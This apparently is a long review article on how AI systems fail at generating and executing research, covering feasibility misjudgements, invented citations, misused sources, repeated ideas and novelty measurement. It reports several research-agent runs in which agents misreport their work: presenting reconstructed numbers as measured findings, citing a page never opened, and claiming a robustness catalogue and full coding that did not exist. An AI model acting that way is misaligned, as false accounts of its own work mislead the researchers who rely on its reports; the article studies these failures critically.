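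The later study used newer models, but its tasks were also different. Zhou and colleagues gave the models a budget and required a resource plan, so a proposal could hardly omit its costs. They also used an LLM judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to score feasibility, and compared its scores with human reviews only for novelty. The judge could look up GPU prices instead of relying on a proposal's own arithmetic, which helps it check cost estimates more than time estimates.

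They also varied the budget on three topics. On topics with expensive experiments, a larger budget changed the experiment itself, for example by moving it from a simulation towards the real system. On a topic with cheap experiments, the models spent the extra money on more tests of the same plan. The budget therefore affects which question a proposal can answer as well as whether it is feasible.

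### A vision method cut down to fit

An agent that runs its own experiments can shrink a plan that requires too many resources. In one run described by Fei and colleagues, an agent using MiniMax-M3 planned a vision system for a robot that picks objects out of a bin. The system finds keypoints on an object and uses them to work out where and at what angle to grip it.

The agent trained the system on a CPU and greatly scaled the training down to finish in time. It used images of 64 × 64 pixels, while the published study behind the task used 4056 × 3040, about 3,000 times as many pixels. The agent went through the training data 12 times instead of 139, and it had no real annotated images.

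The reduced system picked up nothing in 50 test bins, while the published method had succeeded 82–91% of the time. Its keypoints were off by 41 mm, against a target of less than 10 mm. Its grip angle was off by 109°, compared with an average of about 127° for orientations chosen at random.

The agent listed these cuts as reasons for the gap but still concluded that the hypothesis was "falsified in its strong form". The experiment showed only that a drastically reduced version fails. Fei and colleagues say the agent should have kept the resolution and training closer to the original or limited its claim to what it could test within the budget.

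Hardware may not have been the real limit. According to the general instructions, agents had a GPU attached, although Fei and colleagues also ran some tasks on CPUs. If this agent had a GPU but did not use it, the plan may have been more feasible within the four hours allowed for each run than the agent estimated.

Fei and colleagues found a clear misjudgement of feasibility in 79 of their 800 runs (9.9%). The count ranged from 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 24 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. These figures probably understate how often models propose infeasible research when they choose their own topics, because the tasks came from published papers. For most tasks, Fei and colleagues had also excluded papers that required laboratory work or unavailable data.

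### Bold ideas and uncertain assumptions

One objection to a strict feasibility filter is that it would leave only safe ideas, because important research often begins with an assumption most experts doubt. Some evidence supports this. A reviewer in the 2024 study wrote of one human idea that it would not be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work". In *AlphaIdeaBench*, the same proposals that scored near the maximum on feasibility averaged at most 1.87 out of 5 for scenario novelty, meaning they rarely moved a problem into a new setting. This doesn't prove that the budget caused the low novelty, but it does show that proposals can score high on feasibility without being adventurous.

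An uncertain assumption is much less of a problem if the proposal states it and tests it early. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and its success depends entirely on an assumption that has a 30% chance of being true. A researcher who runs such projects in full spends an average of 33 weeks per success (10 ÷ 0.3). If a one-week pilot can show whether the assumption holds, each attempt takes one week, plus ten more in the 30% of cases that pass, for an average of four weeks. That is about 13 weeks per success (4 ÷ 0.3), so the researcher has time to try more ideas that are unlikely to work.

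The idea that relied on a model flagging its own hallucinations could start with a simple pilot. The researcher would take 200 answers already known to be right or wrong, ask the model to flag the false ones, and count the misses and false alarms. Checking a step like this first, instead of leaving it to the fallback plan, would take no more work and could save the rest of the project.

A pilot is less useful when it takes nearly as long as the project. If the pilot took eight weeks instead of one, each attempt would take 11 weeks on average, longer than running the project without it. The drone plan may have this problem, since a researcher would learn little from a simulation about how the swarm copes with a real earthquake. Such a proposal needs a smaller claim that the researcher can test sooner, for example that weighting votes by confidence helps at all.

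Hidden assumptions are more dangerous than stated ones because nobody knows to test them. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence* attributes many feasibility failures to proposals that "rely on implicit, unparameterized execution assumptions", even when the underlying idea is sound. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) prompts the model to strengthen an idea's feasibility assumptions and failure modes, and to narrow the idea to a study of one or two weeks if it is too broad. This could expose some hidden assumptions, but the narrowing might also remove what made the idea bold.

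A model's list of its assumptions will leave out any that it treats as fact. The "CASPAC-SD" proposal, for example, would probably not have listed its false assumption that LLaMA-2 has an encoder, because it states this as fact. Reviewers who see only the text can miss such errors too. This may partly explain why, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), scores for LLM ideas fell much further than scores for human ideas after researchers carried out the ideas.

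## Hallucination: invented sources and false claims

The "CASPAC-SD" proposal refers to an encoder that LLaMA-2 does not have. This is a hallucination, which is content that a model states as fact but that is false or has no source. A made-up figure counts even if it is right, because a reader can't tell it apart from the wrong ones.

Hallucinations in proposals take four main forms. The table gives a hypothetical example of each, from a proposal for the self-checking method in the geography experiment.

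| Type | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | The proposal cites a paper showing that separate checking halves errors, but no such paper exists | Search for the paper |
| Real citation that does not support the claim | The proposal cites a real paper on checking arithmetic as proof that checking works for geography | Read the paper |
| False statement about data or methods | "The dataset gives a source for every answer", when it contains only the answers | Open the dataset |
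| Mechanism with no support | "A fresh session restores facts that the model had forgotten", with no evidence that this happens | Look for evidence for each step |

All four are faulty inclusions, but some are much harder to find than others. Searching for a title takes seconds, while judging a mechanism may require an expert. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also distinguishes invented papers from real papers cited with wrong details, such as the year or author. Wrong details are less serious because a reader can usually still find the paper and check the claim.

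### Conjectures and assumptions

A conjecture is a guess that the author presents as a guess. For example, a proposal might suggest that separate checking could help because the model can't copy its first answer, which is a conjecture even if the experiment proves it wrong. It would be a hallucination to claim that earlier studies had established the effect when no such studies exist.

A proposal can also state an unrealistic assumption openly. The assumption in "We assume that the model answers 95% of the checking questions correctly" may be far too optimistic, but a reader can see it and test it. If the proposal instead states "The model answers 95% of the checking questions correctly" and nobody has measured this, the claim is both an unrealistic assumption and a hallucination.

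One of the runs that Fei and colleagues analysed falls near this boundary. An agent running on MiniMax-M3 was combining the results of earlier trials that measured weight gain. It couldn't read the numbers from one source because the tables were images, so it assumed a typical weight gain for the control group and worked out the missing averages from remarks in the text.

The agent called this step a "reconstruction", which makes it an assumption, but then reported effect sizes and confidence intervals as findings, including a "significantly negative" effect at the highest dose. A reader would think these results were based on measurements.

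### Invented sources

Fei and colleagues call invented citations and data with no traceable source "hallucinated evidence." In one case, another agent running on MiniMax-M3 compared how much rating agencies disagree about companies' environmental and social performance in developed and emerging European markets. Its report listed six agencies' ratings of Volkswagen, including a B from MSCI and a 72 from EcoVadis, and cited a page on the company's website as the primary source.

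The agent never opened that page. Its log contains only failed attempts to open other Volkswagen addresses, so the ratings came from search results or from the model's memory. They could be correct, but the conclusion depended heavily on them, because Volkswagen had the widest disagreement of any company in the data. Only someone with the log could tell that the agent had not read its source. Runs with hallucinated evidence ranged from 13 in 100 for GLM-5.2 to 61 in 100 for GPT-5 mini.

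Invented citations tend to look normal. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 of them in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Sixty-six were entirely invented, and most of those had titles that suited the field. One was "Leveraging large language models for financial forecasting", attributed to a plausible but nonexistent journal, the "International Journal of Financial Technology".

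An invented reference can also carry the names of real researchers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, found a reference that listed prominent scholars in the field as authors. They had not written the paper and had published nothing together that year. Checking a reference therefore means looking up the paper, even when the authors are familiar.

### How often papers contain invented references

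In an early test summarised in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They checked all 636 references and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were invented.

More recent studies have checked finished papers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang and colleagues had three coding agents write 39 papers each and looked for references that matched no real publication. Meng and colleagues also looked for such references in their audit of ScientistOne and four other research systems.

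In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from the scientific literature in general to known publications. Some references failed to match even before LLMs were widely used, often because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers subtracted this earlier failure rate and attributed the excess to hallucination. This method estimates the total number of invented references but does not identify them.

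| Papers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written: Codex with GPT-5.4 | Papers with invented references | 8% |
| AI-written: Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Papers with invented references | 36% |
| AI-written: Kimi Code with K2.5 | Papers with invented references | 72% |
| AI-written: worst of the five systems | Invented references | 21% |
| AI-written: ScientistOne | Invented references | 0 of 337 |
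| General: arXiv preprints, August 2025 | Invented references (estimate) | 0.39% |
| General: SSRN preprints, August 2025 | Invented references (estimate) | 1.91% |

The percentage of papers that contain invented references is not comparable to the percentage of references that are invented. If each reference had a 1% chance of being invented, 26% of papers with 30 references would contain at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰).

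Invented references are rare in the general literature, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 in 2025 across the four collections they studied. Most affected papers contain only a few. The researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85% of the suspected inventions were still there.

The problem also appears to be growing. *Testing Our Foundations* found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent meeting.

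None of these audits covers research proposals, so the rates they found may not apply. Proposals usually cite fewer papers, but they have also been checked less.

### Misused sources and false accounts of methods

A model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. Fei and colleagues call this "citation decorrelation". In their example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 was studying the boundary between the Earth's core and mantle, where some regions weaken seismic waves more than others. The agent argued that this weakening comes from the minerals in sunken ocean crust, but cited a real paper that links it to temperature.

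The paper's explanation was heat, not composition, but a reader would have to know the paper or open it to notice the error. The paper was on the right topic and the agent's figures were real, so searching for the title would not have revealed the problem.

False statements about methods can be just as hard to find. An LLM judge gave full marks to a run in which an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two historical texts on heredity and environment. The agent claimed in its report that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 environmental remarks in one text and 14 claims about heredity in the other. No such catalogue existed. The code contained only 10 environmental and 11 hereditary features, which the agent had scored itself. The agent also claimed to have coded both texts "in full", although the copies it downloaded were cut short.

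In a proposal, the sentence about the catalogue would only be a plan, which can't be false in this way. But a proposal can still make false claims about things that already exist, such as the contents of a dataset or the parts of a model.

### TruthHypo: testing hypotheses against later papers

An unsupported mechanism is harder to identify than a cited paper that doesn't exist, because a new hypothesis always goes beyond the published evidence. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) approached this problem in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* by asking models about discoveries that came after their training data.

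Their benchmark, TruthHypo, uses the biomedical knowledge graph PubTator 3.0. Each point in the graph is an entity such as a gene, chemical or disease, and each link is a relation reported in a paper, for example that a chemical reduces the activity of a gene. Xiong and colleagues treated links from papers published before 2023 as existing knowledge. They based the test questions on links from papers published in 2024 or later, and kept a link only if several papers reported it and the older part of the graph had no link between the same two entities.

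They also added pairs with no recorded relation, for a total of 2,024 questions. For each pair, the model reasons step by step and chooses one of three answers. For a chemical and a gene, the choices are a positive relation, a negative relation or no relation.

Xiong and colleagues tested four models, all now dated. Each model answered under four conditions: from memory alone, with links from the older part of the graph, with passages from older papers, and with both links and passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

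| Model | Memory only | With graph | With papers | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 43.7 | 44.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0 | 60.2 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 62.2 | 60.8 | 67.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B did little better than the 41% a program would score by always giving the most common answer for each type of pair, and slightly worse than that when it had both sources. From memory, it found 98% of the real links, but only because it proposed a link for almost every pair. Of the links it proposed, 67.3% were real, compared with 66.7% for a program that proposed a link every time. GPT-4o was more selective: it found 70% of the real links, and 88% of the links it proposed were real.

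Some answers counted as wrong may be discoveries, because a pair with no link in the graph may be one that nobody has studied. The published links could also be mistaken, although requiring several papers for each link reduces that risk.

### KnowHD: checking the reasoning claim by claim

TruthHypo needs later papers to determine whether a hypothesis was correct, and those don't exist yet for a new idea. Xiong and colleagues therefore built a second tool, KnowHD, which checks the model's reasoning against what was already known.

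An LLM first splits the hypothesis and its rationale into separate claims. For each claim, KnowHD retrieves up to eight passages from papers published before 2023, links from the older graph, or both. An LLM then marks the claim 1 if this material supports it and 0 if it does not. The groundedness score is the share of claims that have support:

groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose a model is asked how compound X affects gene G (both hypothetical) and answers that X reduces the gene's activity. KnowHD might split the model's reasoning into four claims.

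| Claim | Evidence from before 2023 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| X blocks enzyme E | The graph has a negative link between X and E | 1 |
| Enzyme E increases the activity of G | A retrieved passage reports this | 1 |
| Patients who take X have little of the protein that G produces | None | 0 |
| X therefore reduces the activity of G | None that states this directly | 0 |

The groundedness score is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. TruthHypo then compares the answer with the later papers. If they report that X reduces the activity of G, the hypothesis is correct, even if the model made up the claim about patients. The hypothesis is wrong if they report the opposite, perhaps because X also affects G in some other way, however well grounded the other claims are.

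The fourth claim is the hypothesis itself, which is new, so no earlier paper states it. The LLM may still accept it if the retrieved material implies it, but otherwise the hypothesis loses a mark for being new.

A low score can also mean that KnowHD had too little to check claims against. When GPT-4o-mini answered the chemical and gene questions from memory, KnowHD found support for 45% of its claims using the graph alone, 67% using papers alone and 74% using both. The claims were the same each time, so an unsupported claim is not necessarily false.

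### How well groundedness predicted the truth

Better-grounded hypotheses were more often correct. With both sources, GPT-4o-mini answered 61% of the chemical and gene questions correctly. Among its hypotheses with groundedness above 80%, 73% were correct, but more than a quarter were still wrong.

Xiong and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write five hypotheses per question and kept the one with the highest groundedness. With both sources, accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 59.9% in the main test. When the model worked from memory, a majority vote among the five was more accurate than choosing by groundedness (61.9% compared with 59.8%). Choosing by groundedness can change the prediction only if the five hypotheses give different answers. In the invented example, it would tend to select a version without the claim about patients, but the prediction would be the same.

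When well-grounded hypotheses failed, the model had typically made one of two errors. Sometimes it concluded that two entities were unrelated despite evidence of a connection. Other times it only paraphrased the sources without forming a hypothesis, which is an easy way to get a high groundedness score.

Finally, Xiong and colleagues tested free-form hypotheses, which are closer to real proposals. Two experts saw 54 pairs, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis, and picked the one they thought more likely to be true. They chose the well-grounded one 59% of the time. The paper reports this as statistically significant, but the evidence is weak, because 59% of 54 is about 32 and guessing would give 27 on average. Nobody had tested the hypotheses, so the experts were judging only plausibility.

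### What retrieving papers corrects

In their review *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) list retrieval and knowledge graphs among the remedies for hallucination. Retrieval works best against invented citations. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked 641 references that three AI tools from mid-2025 suggested for literature reviews. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches the web before answering, invented none of its references, and 78% of them were correct in every detail. Across all three tools, 408 of the 641 references were real papers with at least one wrong detail.

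Software can also check references after the model has written them. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that looks up each reference in four databases and deletes any that it classifies as hallucinated. Deleting a reference doesn't fix the claim it supported, so the author has to find other evidence, present the claim as a conjecture or remove it.

A lookup would not have caught the misused paper about the Earth's mantle, because that paper exists. Meng and colleagues require that a cited work exists and that its content matches the author's description. ScientistOne has an LLM compare each citation with the cited paper's abstract, which should catch some misreadings but can miss details that appear only in the full text. The figure of 0 invented references out of 337 does not show whether the cited papers support the claims.

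Retrieval can fail to supply a missing fact because the agent finds a paper but can't read it. An agent running on GLM-5.2 needed to know how much energy it takes to produce argan oil, but the most relevant paper was behind a paywall. It cited the paper only to show that such a study existed, and estimated the energy from figures for rapeseed and coconut. The agent disclosed this, so the estimate was not a hallucination.

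Retrieval can also improve the support for a model's reasoning without improving its conclusions, as GPT-4o-mini's results on TruthHypo's chemical and gene questions show.

| Material supplied to GPT-4o-mini | Claims with support | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 61.3% |
| Graph | 73.0% | 57.7% |
| Papers | 83.2% | 59.8% |
| Both | 78.9% | 61.0% |

With papers, the model made fewer unsupported claims, but its hypotheses were no more accurate. GPT-4o gained about three points on the same questions when it had both sources, so a stronger model may make better use of them. The newest models may gain more, but this study can't show whether they do.

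### Whether hallucinations can supply new hypotheses

Zhang, Khan and colleagues think hallucinations could be useful, and ask whether they are "a bug or a feature". A model that makes things up could keep producing new conjectures, and an LLM could then filter and rank them to recommend which to test. The researchers call this idea unexplored and report no experiment on it.

A false premise can lead to a true hypothesis. A model might invent a study in which compound X blocks enzyme E, and conclude that X reduces the activity of gene G. X might in fact reduce it, through a mechanism that doesn't involve E. And a model that only repeated established facts would never propose anything new.

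But the invented study gives a researcher no reason to test X before any other compound. Suppose that 2% of possible compounds affect the gene. If the model's made-up studies are unrelated to the compounds' real effects, about 2% of its hypotheses will be true, the same as if it had picked compounds at random.

The filter alone would therefore have to separate true hypotheses from false ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. The table compares 100 hypotheses based on made-up evidence with 100 based on real evidence, assuming that 20 of the second group are true.

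| Basis of the 100 hypotheses | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Share of accepted hypotheses that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up evidence | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |
| Real evidence | 18 | 8 | 69% |

The filter helps in both cases, but a researcher who starts from real evidence wastes far fewer experiments. An LLM filter might do worse than this. If it treats the invented study as real, it will rank the hypothesis highly for a bad reason. If it checks the study, as KnowHD would, it will tend to reject the hypotheses that, according to the argument, it should keep.

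TruthHypo provides some evidence against the argument, because hypotheses with less support were less often correct. However, its questions name the two entities to consider, so it can't show whether hallucination leads models to surprising pairs that a careful reader of the literature would overlook.

The argument is strongest where tests are quick. Zhang, Khan and colleagues describe systems that translate a model's guesses into computer code or formal logic, so that a program can reject the wrong ones. A bad guess wastes little time there, whereas Xiong and colleagues note that testing a biomedical hypothesis can take months or years.

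Even when guesses are easy to test, the benefit comes from their variety, not from the false statements behind them. The Stanford agent varied its ideas by adding randomly chosen papers to its prompts. If an interesting hypothesis rests on an invented study, an author can delete the study and present the hypothesis as a conjecture. The idea is just as new, and a reviewer can judge it without being misled about the evidence.

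## Missing prior work and repeated ideas

Invented sources make an idea look better supported than it is. Missing sources can also mislead readers, by making the idea look newer than it is. To judge novelty, a reader has to compare the idea with earlier work, and can use only the papers that the proposal cites or that the reader already knows or looks up.

### How an omission makes an idea look new

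For example, a hypothetical proposal called "Epistemic Echo Isolation" is meant to make language models' answers more accurate, but it does not mention Chain-of-Verification, the published method used as the worked example in the Stanford template.

| Stage in the invented proposal | Step in Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|
| "Seed response" | Draft an answer |
| "Echo probes" aimed at each claim | Write verification questions about the draft |
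| "Isolated resonance" | Answer those questions |
| "Harmonic consolidation" | Revise the draft |

A reviewer who knows Chain-of-Verification will recognise the method under its new names, and one who doesn't could reasonably call it original. If each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of knowing the earlier paper, there is a 22% chance (0.6³) that all three miss the overlap and a 43% chance that only one notices it. In the second case, the average novelty score may still be high. Reviewers were similarly split on "Semantic Divergence Minimization", which only one of three considered highly novel.

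A proposal that omits prior work usually omits a baseline too. If an experiment compares "Epistemic Echo Isolation" only with a plain model, the measured gain will include whatever Chain-of-Verification already gives.

### Repeated work, duplicates and unexplained combinations

Reviewers call an idea "not novel" for several reasons. The table separates them, again with invented examples based on the geography experiment.

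| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition of published work | The model proposes self-checking, which other researchers have already published | Search the literature for the steps of the method, not its name |
| Duplicates among a model's own ideas | The model proposes "self-checking" and, 200 ideas later, "self-auditing" with the same steps | Compare the ideas with one another |
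| Unexplained combination | The model adds translation into French to self-checking, with no reason to expect a benefit | Ask what the combination can do that its parts can't |

A proposal that repeats published work has omitted prior work. Fei and colleagues call this "redundant discovery" when a research agent does it. Adding the citation credits the earlier researchers, but if the proposal fully matches their work, it has nothing new to test. It could still be worthwhile as a replication, provided the author presents it as one.

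Duplicate ideas waste the time of whoever sorts through them and make the model's output look more varied than it is, though repetition doesn't make an individual proposal worse.

If a proposal combines methods without explaining why, one added sentence can be enough to supply the motivation. For example, combining self-checking with a document search makes sense if the model tends to repeat its errors when checking its own answers, because the documents are an independent source.

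It is hard to tell when a repeated idea is plagiarism, because a proposal alone doesn't show whether the model reproduced a paper from its training data or arrived at the same method independently. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) reports on a commentary that places responsibility for proper attribution on the scientists who use AI tools.

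### How experts traced proposals to their sources

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had experts search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these with the Stanford agent, three on each of 12 topics. The other 14 were published examples from the 2024 study and from an early version of the AI Scientist.

Reviewers in the 2024 study had no particular reason to suspect copying, but Gupta and Pruthi told their 13 experts to presume it and look for the original. To select the 36 new proposals, 12 experts each chose the three out of five closest to their own field. They often spent over an hour comparing a single proposal with possible source papers.

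The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 1 means the document is completely novel, and a 5 means its method matches existing work step by step, as in the invented example. A 4 means the document borrows a significant part of its method, which Gupta and Pruthi compare to "mosaic plagiarism", or patching together other people's work. They then asked the suspected source papers' authors to check the match, and adjusted the scores based on the replies.

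After these checks, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. Including matches that no source author had confirmed, the total was 18 (36%). Only two documents scored 1. Because the sample is small, the 24% figure has a margin of error from chance alone that runs from about 14% to 37%.

### Objections to the threshold

The headline figure depends on counting a 4 as plagiarism. One peer reviewer wanted the scale compared with earlier work on measuring plagiarism of ideas. Gupta and Pruthi replied that they knew of no standard scale, so the line between a 3 and a 4 depends on how much borrowing each expert considers "significant". A step-by-step match is hard to dispute, but a 4 might also fit an ordinary paper that builds on two earlier methods and fails to cite them. The same reviewer suggested that it may be acceptable for people to "forget" or "re-invent" existing work,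 though not to steal it.

The source authors lowered the experts' score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2%. Another reviewer took this as a sign of bias, since most documents had only one expert rater, who was told to presume copying. Gupta and Pruthi call 24% a lower bound because additional experts would have known more papers. Both points are plausible, since more raters would find more sources but would also report more weak matches for the source authors to reject.

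A more serious problem is that the experts never examined human proposals. In response, Gupta and Pruthi used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to extract complaints of copying from peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from 2016 and 2017. The share of papers with complaints that would merit a score of 4 or 5 ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% across conferences and was about 3% overall.

This comparison doesn't establish that people repeat published work less often than language models do. The conference reviewers weren't told to look for sources, and reviewers of the AI proposals had also missed overlaps when they weren't told to look. A fair test would give the same experts human and AI proposals with the labels removed. It could use the 49 human ideas from the 2024 study, some of which might well repeat published work too.

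### Why 4,000 ideas became about 200

Duplicates are easier to count, because software can compare a model's ideas with one another. When Si and colleagues removed duplicates from the 4,000 seed ideas on each topic, about 200 (5%) remained, even though they had instructed the model not to repeat earlier ideas.

The count depends on the cutoff for similarity. If the lists of numbers *a* and *b* represent two ideas, their similarity is

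cos θ = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

where θ is the angle between them. The agent's cutoff of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, so it treats any two ideas less than 37° apart as the same. A stricter definition of a duplicate, such as 0.9, would leave more than 200 ideas, and a looser one would leave fewer.

Similarity also doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose ideas A and B score 0.82, B and C also score 0.82, but A and C score only 0.70. If the cutoff for duplicates is between 0.70 and 0.82, a program that keeps A first will drop B and keep C, leaving two distinct ideas. If it keeps B first, it will drop A and C, leaving one.

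These numbers depend on wording as well as method. "Epistemic Echo Isolation" might score below 0.8 against a plain description of Chain-of-Verification, while two different methods for the same task might score above 0.8 because they share vocabulary. The figure of 200 is therefore a rough estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one prompt and one similarity cutoff, not a limit on how many ideas a model can generate.

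The steep decline is probably real, though. In a smaller run, Gupta and Pruthi got 138 unique ideas from 500, or 28%. If the larger run started at the same rate, its first 500 ideas included 138 unique ones and the next 3,500 added only about 60.

They also compared AI-written titles and abstracts with those of human papers on the same topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's texts were 81% as spread out as the human ones, and GPT-4o's were 72% as spread out. One reviewer objected that the human papers had many authors, while each AI set came from a single model. That makes the comparison unfair as a test of individual creativity, but it is the right one for someone deciding whether to put a question to one model many times or to many people once.

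### A preference for connecting existing work

Ideas can also be similar in type without being duplicates. Chen and colleagues classified each idea by motivation and method, using seven categories for each, and compared the nine models' ideas with those in the published papers.

| Type of idea | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation: connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
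| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

To match the human mix of motivations, 38.2% of Qwen3-8B's ideas would need a different label. Nearly all of that difference, 37.6 percentage points, comes from the model's surplus of ideas in the connecting category.

Chen and colleagues also summarized ideas from people and from two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one sentence each and compared the main verbs. The main verb was "integrate" for 34.2% of the models' ideas and 2.35% of the human ideas. People more often replaced one component of an existing method (9.13%, against 0.92% for the models) or separated two things that earlier work had treated as one.

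The set-up may have encouraged this preference. Chen and colleagues gave the models four to eight related papers and asked for gaps across them, which invites an answer that connects the papers. The human authors had years of other reading and failed experiments to draw on. But the preference persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, and when two of the models worked from summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts.

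Combining existing ideas is not a failure in itself. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) defends AI-generated results by arguing that a large share of human research also applies a known technique to a new problem or joins ideas from two fields. It cites an analysis of almost 18 million papers that found the most cited papers combined conventional knowledge with an unusual pairing of earlier work.

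That defence works best for unusual pairings, but Chen and colleagues found mostly familiar ones. The two models tended to take a popular concept, such as diffusion policies or in-context learning, and combine it with a related one. When both models worked from the same papers, their ideas were more similar to each other (0.83 on average) than to the human idea (0.72 for one model and 0.78 for the other).

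GPT-5.4-mini, which labelled the ideas, judged few of the combinations to be superficial. It labelled 20.6% of Qwen3-8B's ideas and 13.7% of Qwen3-32B's as superficial combinations, but no more than 1.2% for any of the other seven models. GPT-5.4-mini was itself one of those seven, and it may accept weak reasons that are fluently written. If its labels are roughly right, the stronger models usually give some reason for a combination, but they propose combinations too often.

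### Reasoning models and missing null hypotheses

The largest survey of working scientists on this subject, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers other fields. It started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's central puzzle and background, and 26 language models proposed hypotheses without seeing the paper's own. Then 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses derived from their own papers for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt them.

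Models that reason at length before answering produced a wider range of hypotheses than ordinary chat models, whose ideas were tightly clustered. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that turning on extended reasoning narrowed the mix of ideas. With reasoning on, the share of ideas that connect separate lines of work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

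Bao and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models and measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues changed the setting within one model and counted types of idea. A model that proposes combining batteries with sensors, then proteins with graphs, then climate data with language models covers many subjects with a single type of idea. Reasoning could plausibly increase the range of subjects while reducing the range of types.

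The models proposed almost no null hypotheses, which are claims that there is no effect, relationship or difference, for example that self-checking does not change accuracy on geography questions. Bao and colleagues write in their abstract that no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses. Their detailed results support a slightly weaker claim, that people proposed them infrequently and each of the 26 models did so even less often. Even agents that could search the web rarely proposed one.

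Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the literature, because scientists tend to publish only their positive findings. When a field accepts an effect on weak evidence, the most useful new idea may be that the effect doesn't exist, and these models would seldom propose it. The models that Bao and colleagues name, such as DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

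### The study of 936 AI scientists

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint, reports on more recent agents. Torres (2026) writes in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, that 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories produced 936 studies over twelve weeks. Raters who did not know which papers came from agents scored the agents' studies higher than recent human preprints on rigour and on keeping claims in proportion, but lower on novelty and significance.

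The setup described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) may have limited the novelty of the agents' research. Human operators set the research topics, budgets and hardware, and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so that other agents could check every result by running code. An agent with an ambitious idea about larger models, or about anything outside a computer, would have had little chance to pursue it.

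### Why experts can still rate AI ideas as more novel

The 2024 reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, which is compatible with all of this evidence. They judged one idea at a time, after the agent had removed the duplicates. They saw at most a few ideas from each topic's pool of about 200 and could not have known that the model had written many of them over and over.

The repetition starts to matter when many people use the same model. Suppose 20 research teams each pick one idea at random from the same 200. There is a 63% chance that at least two teams pick the same idea, even though each team's reviewers might find its idea original.

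Novelty scores also depend on what the rater knows. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists gave lower novelty scores to ideas that resembled their own hypotheses, although they also considered those ideas more feasible, more likely to be true and more worth adopting. Raters can fairly easily judge how much an idea differs from work they know, but an idea from literature they don't know, described in unfamiliar terms, will seem new even if someone published it years ago. Gupta and Pruthi's experts were looking for such earlier papers, and four of the documents they examined came from the 2024 study.

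The 2024 study also compared AI ideas with a particular set of human ideas, which researchers wrote within ten days for a fee. An AI idea can be more novel than those and still closely match published work. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, which does little to show that they were new.

The raters in the 936-agent study instead compared finished studies with preprints that people had chosen to write and publish. A finished study shows what the new idea amounts to in practice, which a proposal may not. This may also help explain the larger fall in scores for AI ideas in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*.

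## Which failures are most common

The ranking of failures can depend on what researchers count. They have counted complaints in reviews, failed rubric items, and runs in which a failure happens at least once.

Suppose a grader marks ten plans against a rubric with eight items about method details and two about baselines. Every plan fails one item about details, and five also fail both items about baselines. A reviewer then records only the worst problem in each plan, treating a missing baseline as worse than a missing detail.

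| What the researcher counts | Missing details | Missing baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with the failure at least once | 10 of 10 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Failed rubric items | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Complaints in the reviews | 5 | 5 |

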